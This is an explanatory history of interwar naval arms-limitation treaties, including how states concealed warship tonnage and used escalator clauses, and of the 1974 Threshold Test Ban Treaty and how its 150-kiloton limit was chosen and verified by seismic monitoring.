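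Suspicion came mostly from ship designers. When British naval intelligence passed on the announced tonnage of the cruiser Mogami in 1935, the Royal Navy's Director of Naval Construction reportedly replied that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. He could not see how anyone could fit such guns and engines into 8,500 tons.

Published dimensions also suggested that Mogami was heavier than declared. The American sheet of 1942 gave her a draught of 14 feet 9 inches, at which 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of the box around her underwater hull. But the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* had given 18 feet in July 1937, according to Warshipsresearch. At 18 feet, a hull of the same fullness weighs roughly 10,500 tons, although some of the extra depth could have been fuel. Naval intelligence eventually raised its estimate to 14,000 tons but printed it beside the old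 draught. At that weight and draught, the hull would fill 88 per cent of its box, as a barge's does.

The false draught declared for Bismarck also misled the British about German strategy. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Germany declared 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet in July 1936. The Director of Naval Construction inferred from the wide, shallow hull that Germany meant to use the ship mainly in the Baltic, against the Soviet Union. By early 1937 some naval intelligence officers argued, correctly, that the Germans were probably lying and that a larger, deeper ship might be meant for raiding in the Atlantic. The blog cites no documents, but its account fits the German figures.

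The doubt lasted until Bismarck sank in May 1941. A British officer who watched her sink told the Daily Express (1941) that she looked nearer 50,000 tons than 35,000. *Bismarck's Tonnage*, a newspaper article held by the National Library of New Zealand, objected that nobody could judge displacement accurately by looking at a ship. The officer's estimate was close to Bismarck's fully loaded weight of about 49,100 tons, but no observer could have worked out her standard displacement, which excludes fuel, by eye.

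### Why they seldom protested

Each party had promised by treaty to report truthfully, so accusing it of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law. Navy General Board argues that such a charge would have had consequences far beyond naval affairs and needed solid evidence, which governments did not have. Britain, France and the United States instead hedged by writing clauses into the later treaties that let them build bigger if others did.

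Weak evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain once had a suspect ship in its own dockyard. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia off Spain, and she put into Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval staff could easily see that she was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had announced. They told their superiors, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome. Britain was trying to repair relations with Italy after the war in Ethiopia and had little to gain from a quarrel over 1,700 tons. A protest would not have brought the cruiser within the limit. The only practical remedy was for Britain to exceed the limits too, which would have cost money and perhaps ended the treaties.

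### How much the extra tonnage mattered

Critics of the treaties argue that they constrained the United States and Britain while their future enemies cheated. Cheating could give a ship a considerable advantage in a single fight. Bismarck exceeded the 35,000-ton limit by 6,700 tons, which her designers could use for protection, while British designers were making painful compromises over far smaller amounts. Many of the ships that the British and Americans sent against the oversized ships had been designed to the 35,000-ton limit.

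Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the treaties still limited how far anyone could cheat. It was better to meet a nominal 10,000-ton cruiser that weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns, which a navy free of limits might have built. Fleet totals support this. The German battleships Scharnhorst, Gneisenau, Bismarck and Tirpitz together exceeded their declared weights by about 24,000 tons, or two thirds of one treaty battleship. The number of battleships mattered more than their hidden weight, and nobody can hide a battleship for long. In early 1938 Britain and France had 18 battleships against two rebuilt Italian ones and none in German service, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981).

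Cheating could apparently also produce a bad ship, such as Mogami. According to Navypedia, her hull was so weak that it deformed in even slightly rough water, and a typhoon severely damaged her and a sister ship soon after they entered service. Japan had to add weight to make the class safe. The fault lay more in trying to fit too many guns and too much engine power on too light a ship than in the extra tonnage. A designer free to use 12,000 tons from the beginning would probably have built a sounder and more dangerous cruiser.

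Even the false declarations helped other navies estimate a ship's weight, since they understood that a ship declared at 35,000 tons might weigh 40,000 but not 60,000. After Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936, it no longer had to declare anything. The British and Americans then expected its new battleships to weigh at least 43,000 tons, according to Navy General Board, but the first of them, Yamato, weighed more than 60,000.

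## The London treaties: renegotiation, escalator clauses and Japan's withdrawal

Japan broke no treaty when it laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, because it had already left the naval agreements. The Washington treaty had told its parties how to leave, and also how to change the limits while staying in. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States has three articles on the subject:

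- Article XXI let any power ask for a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference on technical and scientific developments once the treaty had run for eight years, which meant after August 1931.
- Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. The others would then consult, and if they could not agree on temporary changes, each could suspend its own obligations too.
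- Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after any one power gave notice. A single notice ended the treaty for all five, who then had to meet in conference within a year.

Under these terms, a government that felt threatened in peacetime by another country's shipbuilding could only request a conference, which might agree on nothing, or end the treaty for everyone. This mattered less for battleships, because the five signatories owned most of the modern ones, but far more countries could build cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

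### The failure at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit those smaller ships. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans wanted to apply the battleship ratios to them. The United States would get about 250,000 tons of cruisers, which fit the number it planned to build. Britain still wanted 70 cruisers and could not afford that many at 10,000 tons each. It proposed dividing cruisers into heavy and light, with the light ones limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns.

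Seventy light cruisers would have come to 525,000 tons, more than twice the total the United States proposed, which would have allowed Britain only 33. The two governments agreed on the definition of a ton, but the United States wanted a few large ships for the Pacific and Britain wanted many small ones for its shipping routes, so no single total suited both. Britain also proposed limiting battleships to 28,500 tons and 13.5-inch guns, a calibre that only Britain used. Japan wanted a ratio of 70 per cent instead of 60. The talks ended without a treaty.

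### What the parties agreed in London in 1930

By January 1930, when the five powers met in London, the Depression had made every government keener to save money. The treaty they signed on 22 April extended the ban on starting new battleships to the end of 1936, with an exception for French and Italian ships that were already due to be started. The United States agreed to give up three more old battleships, Britain five and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9.

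Each of the three powers could keep one of these ships for training if it removed most of the armour and enough boilers to limit the ship's speed to 18 knots. Japan kept the Hiei on these terms. After leaving the treaties, it converted her back into a fighting ship, which gave it a tenth battleship without building a new one.

The new part of the treaty, printed by NavWeaps, set totals for smaller ships. Only the United States, the British Empire and Japan accepted them:

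| Standard displacement, tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

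The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Splitting cruisers by gun size solved the problem over which the Geneva conference had failed, since the Americans could have more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. But light cruisers could still weigh 10,000 tons, and both Japan and the United States went on to build large ones.

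The hardest point was Japan's limit of 60 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage, because its admirals demanded 70 per cent. Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, suggested a compromise, according to the historian John Ferris in Webster's collection. The United States kept its right to 18 heavy cruisers but agreed to delay the last three. It would have 15 by 1935, or 150,000 tons, and Japan's 108,400 tons would then be 72 per cent of the American figure. The sixteenth ship could not be finished before 1936, when Japan's ratio would fall to 68 per cent. The last two could not be finished until 1937 and 1938, after the treaty had expired. This allowed the Americans to tell the Senate that the ratio was 60 per cent, while the Japanese cabinet could say that it was about 70 in practice.

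The negotiators also widened the definition of an aircraft carrier to cover a ship "whatever its displacement", which closed the gap that Japan had meant to use for the Ryujo. But a cruiser with a landing deck still counted as a cruiser as long as carrying aircraft was not its only purpose, and each navy could fit such decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. Submarines had their own definition of standard displacement, which left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water as well as fuel.

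The treaty exempted ships of up to 600 tons from its totals. A warship between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. The treaty added these conditions because weight was a poor guide to how dangerous a ship below 2,000 tons was.

### The escalator clause

France and Italy refused to join the part of the treaty that contained these totals. Britain had to be able to match their fleets in the Mediterranean, and it could not safely promise a fixed number of destroyers while two neighbours promised nothing. The negotiators therefore added Article 21, an escalator clause, meaning a provision that lets parties exceed a limit, usually in step with one another, when an outside power or a violator builds beyond it. It worked as follows:

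1. One of the three parties decides that new construction by a country outside the totals has materially affected its national security. Its own opinion is sufficient.
2. It notifies the other two, stating how many extra tons it needs, in which categories, and why.
3. It may then build or keep the extra tonnage. The others have no veto, and the clause sets no waiting period.
4. Each of the others may make a proportionate increase in the same categories.
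5. All three consult through diplomatic channels.

The fourth step was meant to preserve the ratios, so that a British response to France would not give Britain an advantage over Japan. But American officials could not agree on whether its wording allowed the United States to add heavy cruisers in response to another party adding light ones.

Governments first used the escalator clause, Article 21, in 1936, to avoid scrapping old ships. The treaty's totals applied on 31 December 1936, the day it expired, so each navy had to dispose of its surplus by then. In May Britain tried to settle its destroyer surplus by friendly negotiation. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, preferred that Britain formally invoke the clause. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, he reserved the right to a proportionate increase if it did.

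Britain invoked the escalator clause on 15 July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit, an increase of 26.7 per cent. The United States, with the same limit, could also keep 40,000 tons, and Japan could keep 26.7 per cent of its 105,500 tons, or about 28,000. *Old Naval Vessels* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Horowhenua Chronicle, states that the United States matched the British figure "very reluctantly" and that Japan also claimed 15,598 tons of submarines because it had only 11,059 tons of suitable destroyers.

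Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the category that the first party had named, and Britain had not named submarines. The Americans suggested that Japan invoke the clause in its own right. When Japan agreed on 17 December, American officials gave its embassy a statement, reproduced in *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*. In it, they accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of its own security needs, provided that it used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

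On the same day, Winston Churchill asked in the House of Commons about five old British cruisers due for scrapping. Sir Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, replied that Britain would invoke Article 21 to keep them because the international situation was worsening (Hansard, 1936). Strictly, the clause could be invoked only in response to new construction by an outside power, which Hoare did not mention. The Americans had already said they would not object. By the end, the parties were treating a clause written for one kind of threat as a general permission, although they still followed its procedure and told one another what they were keeping.

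### Japan gives notice

By then Japan had given notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. It did so on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for the treaty to expire at the end of 1936. Hiroshi Saito, its ambassador in Washington, delivered an explanation with the notice. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he said his government's policy was to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would.

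The decision owed much to a quarrel inside the Japanese navy. As Peter Mauch explains in the Webster collection, one group of officers, later known as the treaty faction, thought the navy existed to deter the United States. They believed American industry was so strong that even 70 per cent would not bring victory, and that an unlimited race would leave Japan with a worse ratio than diplomacy could get. The fleet faction, led by Kato Kanji, thought the navy existed to fight the Americans and could not accept less than 70 per cent. If talks failed, they expected Japan to reach that level by building.

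The treaty faction prevailed in 1930, when Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet accepted the London compromise over the objections of the naval staff, which then accused the government of infringing its right of command. A year later the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley published a book revealing that the United States had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference. Ferris argues that the disclosure discredited the Washington treaty and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the Japanese liberals who had supported the agreements.

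In October 1934, Japan's naval staff asked its designers to begin secret work on a battleship with 18-inch guns, which became Yamato. The Washington treaty limited the ships a country built or acquired, so it did not cover design work. The two-year notice period gave the other powers warning that the limits would lapse, but it also gave Japan time to finish its plans before construction became legal.

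Japan's withdrawal ended the treaty's freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific. A 1938 New Zealand Herald editorial, *Japan's Naval Threat*, argued that this freeze had been worth more to Japan than complete freedom to build great battleships. Kato Tomosaburo had made much the same judgment in 1921 when he accepted a 60 per cent ratio.

### A treaty without totals

Under Article XXIII, Japan's notice obliged the powers to meet within a year. The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935, according to the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers and having equality in everything else. Britain and the United States refused to change the ratios, and the Japanese delegation withdrew.

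The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936), who headed the American delegation, told the Senate it was regrettable that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not limit total tonnage. The second omission followed largely from the first. Countries can all accept the same limit on ship size, but limits on total tonnage required them to agree on who could have more, and Japan would no longer accept a smaller total.

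NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the limits:

| Type | Maximum tons | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 14-inch |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 | 6.1-inch |
| Cruiser | 8,000 | 6.1-inch |
| Submarine | 2,000 | 5.1-inch |

The parties also agreed not to start any capital ship under 17,500 tons before 1943. They therefore could not build any warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, except for carriers. Naval Gazing explains that the negotiators wanted to stop navies from building another generation of large cruisers and calling them capital ships. After 1922, designers had built ships right up to the 10,000-ton limit, and the wide gap between permitted sizes left much less to gain from slightly exceeding a limit.

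Because the treaty did not limit total tonnage, it relied more on keeping each party informed of what the others planned to build. Much like the Anglo-German agreement of 1937, it required parties to share yearly building programmes and give four months' notice before laying a keel. The details of each ship had to include its designed speed and engine power. If a party made an important change to a design before laying the keel, it had to report the change and wait another four months.

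The 14-inch gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. A diplomatic telegram published by the Office of the Historian shows that Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Britain planned to ask Japan whether it wished to be the only power opposed. Japan did not accept, and the limit went back to 16 inches.

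Britain had proposed the 14-inch limit and planned to comply with it, but it gained least from the return to 16 inches, which came after its designers had to commit to a gun size. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, and Japan would not say early whether it would accept the lower limit. Britain therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, making five in all. The Americans were working to a later timetable and could switch their North Carolina class to 16-inch guns.

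### Raising the limit in 1938

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty was a second escalator clause, slower than the first. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties then had to consult, aiming to keep any departure as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, every party was free to exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

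Early in 1938 the three governments heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time reported. On 5 February their ambassadors in Tokyo asked Japan for information and an assurance about its shipbuilding. The British note, quoted in Papers Past's *Text of Notes*, requested a reply by 20 February. A Japanese Admiralty official said in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* that giving such an assurance would be "a step back toward the yoke of the ratio system". Japan replied within days. Hansard (1938) records that it refused to give the information or the assurance and declined an invitation to discuss future limits.

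The governments had only reports and a refusal from Japan as evidence. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, and he saw a serious legal objection to using Article 25. He would have preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance, but as written it only let a party change its annual building programme and did not mention the size limit.

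Hull soon gave way on procedure. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed wording in which Japan's refusal to give information left the parties no choice but to accept the reports. The parties thus invoked a clause that required an actual violation on the basis of Japan's silence. The reported figures turned out to be too low, but the same reasoning would have applied equally to a country that was secretive and had committed no violation.

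The parties then had to choose a new tonnage limit. Hull at first wanted no upper limit and threatened independent action if the talks dragged on. American designers had begun sketches for a fast battleship of just over 49,000 tons. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000. The First Sea Lord, Ernle Chatfield, pointed out that a 45,000-ton British ship would be more than 110 feet wide and would not fit the navy's home docks. Britain's chief designer thought Britain could accept 43,000 if pushed.

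Formal talks began on 31 March, and on 30 June, as the three months were running out, the three governments signed a protocol raising the tonnage limit from 35,000 to 45,000. The gun limit stayed at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that 45,000 was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the parties could agree on. He also said that Britain would keep to 40,000 for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same (Hansard 1938). The Americans built their Iowa class to the new limit.

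Britain also had to amend its separate naval agreements with other countries. Germany signed a matching protocol on the same day, and the Soviet Union signed one on 6 July, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938). Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Germany gained more than the others because Bismarck's concealed weight of 41,700 tons now fell within the limit. The treaty was due to run until the end of 1942, but in practice it ended with the outbreak of war in September 1939.

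### Did the treaties hurt the countries that kept them?

Some critics argue that the limits themselves, apart from any cheating, weakened Britain and the United States. Ferris argues that Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald accepted many American demands in 1930 to win support for wider disarmament, and that this "crippled British seapower" in the long term. The cruiser figures partly support his argument. The 70 light cruisers Britain had wanted in 1927 would have needed 525,000 tons, but it settled for 339,000 tons of cruisers of all kinds.

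The ban on new battleships probably did more harm than the limits on their size. Britain could not start replacing its old ships until 1937. Prince of Wales, part of the first replacement programme, had been in commission for less than nine months when it reached Singapore in December 1941. Without the five-year extension of the ban agreed in 1930, Britain might have had several modern battleships before the war, though they would have been early 1930s designs and would have needed funding.

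The main objection to this view is that a cap weakens only a country that would otherwise have paid for more ships. Ferris notes that American reluctance to spend had reduced the 5:5:3 ratio to almost 5:4.5:3 by 1930, so Congress limited the US Navy more tightly than the treaty did. Naval Gazing suggests that the limits even helped the American and British navies, because admirals could ask for money to build up to an agreed figure during the Depression. That is more convincing for the Americans than for the British, who by 1936 were invoking Article 21 to keep destroyers and cruisers they would otherwise have had to scrap.

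The opposite view, roughly that of Japan's treaty faction, is that the treaties postponed a race Japan was bound to lose. Events after the limits lapsed support this view. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, an expansion Japan had no hope of matching. The fleet faction was wrong to think that Japan could reach 70 per cent of American strength by competing.

But Japan would have lost such a race slowly. A battleship took four years or more to build, and most of the ships Congress paid for in 1940 were not ready until 1943 or later. Japan's relative strength was therefore greatest soon after the limits ended, and it went to war in December 1941.

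## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: why 150 kilotons

Unlike the naval treaties, which limited the ships a country could own, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited only underground tests. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Its 150-kiloton threshold was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Both countries could still build and deploy weapons of any size. They could also carry out any number of smaller tests, though they promised to keep the number to a minimum.

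### Why the two governments did not ban all tests

A dispute over inspections prevented a complete test ban in 1963. Daley explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and that inspectors sent to find out might also spy. That year's treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both countries went on testing underground.

By 1974 seismologists had become much better at telling nuclear tests from earthquakes. Before Secretary of State Henry Kissinger visited Moscow that March, his adviser Lodal reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that distant instruments could identify all but about 2 per cent of seismic events stronger than a 5-kiloton test, leaving about four doubtful events a year. Lodal thought cheating below 5 kilotons might improve battlefield weapons but would have little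 strategic effect. Publicly, the United States still insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union would accept monitoring only from outside its territory.

By 1974, inspections were no longer the only obstacle to a complete test ban, and probably not the main one. The Soviet Union proposed such a ban that year, but with a right to withdraw if other nuclear powers did not join. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told colleagues in June that China and France would clearly keep testing, so he considered the offer a manoeuvre against China. The Americans rejected it. They also had their own reasons to keep testing, and Kissinger recommended a threshold partly because it would allow a vigorous American programme and keep the weapons laboratories going.

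Nixon told the meeting, "I never thought that a test ban was any damn good". But he knew the public wanted one, and he expected Congress to hold back American weapons programmes whatever happened. An equal limit would therefore mostly restrain the Soviet Union, which faced no such opposition at home.

The summit also set a deadline. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), both leaders had hoped to agree on limits for long-range nuclear weapons, but neither could settle his government's position in time. A test treaty would give them something to sign. Kissinger expected only an agreement in principle, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted a finished treaty within two days and told Nixon it would improve his standing with the public. Nixon, who was fighting impeachment over Watergate, resigned five weeks after signing the treaty.

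### Choosing the number

The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons laboratories, first proposed a limit on seismic magnitude. Their joint paper, *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), suggested magnitude 5.8, with five stronger tests allowed each year for a limited period. The White House preferred a limit on yield. *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set a single threshold of at least 100 kilotons and accepted up to two slight, unintended breaches a year.

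When the National Security Council met soon afterwards, Kissinger gave the working figure as 150 kilotons. He argued against going much higher because outside estimates of yield could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two. An error of a factor of two might make a 1,000-kiloton test look legal under a 500-kiloton limit, but only a test of up to 300 kilotons under a 150-kiloton limit.

The Soviet side wanted a more complicated arrangement, with no limits on tests below 5 or 10 kilotons and an annual quota for tests between that level and an upper threshold. The Americans objected that a country could set off several explosions at once and count them as one. A Soviet diplomat at the talks later recalled that his country's military and nuclear ministries wanted one or two tests of more than 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on downwards. The Soviet delegation thought this would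 require stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a limit permitting megaton tests would be hard to defend abroad.

Accounts of the final choice differ. Van der Vink and Paine write that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the offer after learning overnight that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on 150. William Hyland, an American official at the summit, told the Soviet diplomat that the American military wanted 600, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200, and that Nixon then asked for 150 at Kissinger's urging. Gromyko was still arguing for 200 when Kosygin told him to sit down and listen.

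Records from the time do not fully support either story. The State Department minutes show that 150 was already the American figure before Nixon left for Moscow. In them, Schlesinger also says that the difference between 75 and 150 mattered little to the United States and that a lower limit might even be better. He may have changed his mind, but the minutes make his overnight insistence less likely. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Moscow, Brezhnev accepts 150 and calls it "a big concession". This fits Hyland's claim that the Soviet side had wanted a higher limit, though the diplomat recorded Hyland's story ten years later and said he could not guarantee it.

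Van der Vink and Paine believe that foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. They think the limit was set at 150 kilotons because that hardly disturbed the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer carry them out there, and its alternative site in Alaska was politically awkward. The Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site where it was thought to have tested explosions of up to about 3,000 kilotons underground.

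### What the limit did to weapon design

A hydrogen bomb has two stages. A fission bomb, the primary, explodes first and compresses the secondary, which contains fusion fuel and usually supplies most of the yield. Suppose a laboratory wants a new 450-kiloton warhead. It cannot test the whole weapon at full yield, but it can do the following:

1. Fire the primary with a dummy secondary, for a yield of perhaps 10 kilotons. This shows whether the part that has to start everything works.
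2. Fire both stages with some of the fuel replaced by inert material, so that the yield stays below 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union had used a similar method for a different reason in 1961, when it tested its largest bomb at about half its designed yield.
3. Calculate the full yield with computer models, and check those models against older tests of large weapons.

The laboratory would still be unsure whether the secondary would burn as predicted at full size. It could accept that risk, choose a smaller warhead or put a proven one on the new missile. Schlesinger told Nixon that the military might have to use "other than the optimal weapons", which he considered inherent in arms agreements. The treaty did not require either country to retire any weapons, and designs that had already passed full-yield tests stayed in the arsenals.

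Yield was also becoming less important. The distance at which an explosion is effective against a missile silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so tripling the yield from 150 to 450 kilotons extends that distance by 44 per cent. A 150-kiloton warhead gains the same advantage by landing 31 per cent closer to the silo. Lodal pointed out that American research was already concentrating on accuracy and that the treaty would not restrict this work.

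American officials disagreed about which side a threshold would favour. Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads, while American designers were better at getting a high yield from a light warhead. Schlesinger thought that, on purely military grounds, a threshold would favour the Soviet Union, because it would let Soviet designers catch up at low yields but stop the Americans from exploring high ones. Kissinger thought it would make it harder for the Soviet Union to use its heavier missiles to deliver larger yields. Both effects were possible, and which mattered more depended on how much each country still needed to learn from large tests.

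### The delayed start

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to the need to complete a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. But in a memorandum written before the summit, Kissinger asked for a start no earlier than January 1976 and ordered a programme to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons before then. At that time, the American position was still that a single threshold should cover peaceful explosions as well. So the Americans wanted the delay for testing from the beginning.

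Both governments could use the time before the cap took effect to speed up their testing. At the June meeting Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed to finish its tests before the 1963 treaty took effect. Nixon suggested that the United States could speed up too, and Schlesinger replied that it planned to.

American tests in this period reached about 300 to 1,050 kilotons, or two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified that these tests had provided enough data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. In 1922, by contrast, the naval powers scrapped battleships that were still under construction.

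### Explosions for peaceful purposes

The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives to create underground storage, stimulate oil and gas fields and experiment with digging canals. Brezhnev wanted the weapons treaty to exclude these explosions and offered to let American observers attend. But an explosion for moving earth can also serve as a weapon test, so without a limit on peaceful explosions, either country could have evaded the 150-kiloton limit by labelling its weapon tests as peaceful.

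Negotiators began work on a second treaty in October 1974. According to Iklé in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, the main difficulty was Soviet interest in excavation explosions above 150 kilotons. American agencies opposed any such exception, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974) noted in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that many in Congress disliked the weapons treaty because they feared this loophole.

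The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to every individual explosion outside the weapons test sites. A country could set off a group of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if monitoring could confirm that each one stayed within 150. The other party could send observers to these large groups. Moscow had refused inspectors for weapons tests but accepted them for these explosions, perhaps because a canal project involves fewer secrets than a weapons site.

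### Sixteen years without ratification

In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit until ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. International law also required both, as signatories that still intended to ratify, not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Neither commitment gave the United States the Soviet test-site data the two sides had agreed to exchange on ratification, and arguments about Soviet compliance continued throughout the 1980s.

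Politicians on both sides of the American debate had reasons to leave the treaty unratified. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted a complete ban and withdrew both treaties from the Senate. Approval there requires a two-thirds majority, and his administration feared that opponents would attach conditions that blocked a complete ban. Ronald Reagan's administration said the treaties needed better verification. Van der Vink and Paine argue that it also wanted to avoid ratification because it would have drawn attention to what further limits might follow.

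The limit was easy to comply with because it still allowed so much testing. Van der Vink and Paine count about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions between the start date and ratification, or roughly 15 and 19 a year.

### A first step or a cosmetic agreement

Nixon told Americans on his return that the treaty significantly extended the work begun in 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Brezhnev had insisted on a pledge to continue talks towards a complete ban but dropped his request for a time limit. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper critical of the agreement, says many people welcomed the signing as the start of that process.

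Before the talks began, Lodal had called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance." The only threshold he quantified was equivalent to 5 to 50 kilotons, so his criticism applies even more strongly to 150. Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned at the June meeting that the public would see a high threshold as no limit at all.

The limit ruled out tests that both countries had recently been carrying out. By the Soviet diplomat's account, the United States carried out seven tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out 18. But he also wrote that both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s, and the treaty's delayed start allowed them to complete much of the remaining work. The evidence from the weapons programmes supports Lodal's view more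 than Nixon's. The treaty's value as a step towards a full ban is harder to judge, because Carter's attempt at one failed and the next serious progress came after the Cold War.

### Ratification and the end of testing

The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had added new inspection protocols, and the treaties entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, before they took effect.

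Public opposition had done more than the threshold to stop Soviet testing. Two tests in Kazakhstan accidentally released radioactive material in 1989, and a popular movement forced the government to wind down the test site there. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Russia continued. The US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium from October 1992, and President Bill Clinton extended it.

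The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) reports that the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and that by early 2008 only 35 of the 44 countries that must ratify it had done so. It had therefore not entered into force, and 150 kilotons remained the ratified limit between the United States and Russia, although neither country was testing.

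## Measuring an underground explosion: the dispute over Soviet compliance

From 1976 until 1990 the United States checked Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit mainly by recording the vibrations from each test outside the Soviet Union, thousands of kilometres away. The Reagan administration concluded that a number of Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the government was misreading the geology of the test site. Most of the disagreement was over a correction of about a quarter of a unit on the magnitude scale.

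### From vibration to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P waves travel through the body of the Earth, squeezing and stretching the rock much as sound does with air, and they reach distant stations first. Rayleigh waves travel along the surface. In the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves because instruments can detect them at great distances even when the explosion is small.

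The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study written for the US Congress, describes three steps. Analysts first calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, from the P waves. They then adjust it for the geology of the test site and convert the result into a yield. The formula for the magnitude is

mb = log (A/T) + C

where A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C allows for the distance between the explosion and the station. The logarithm is to base 10, so a movement ten times as large adds one unit. Analysts average the results from many stations.

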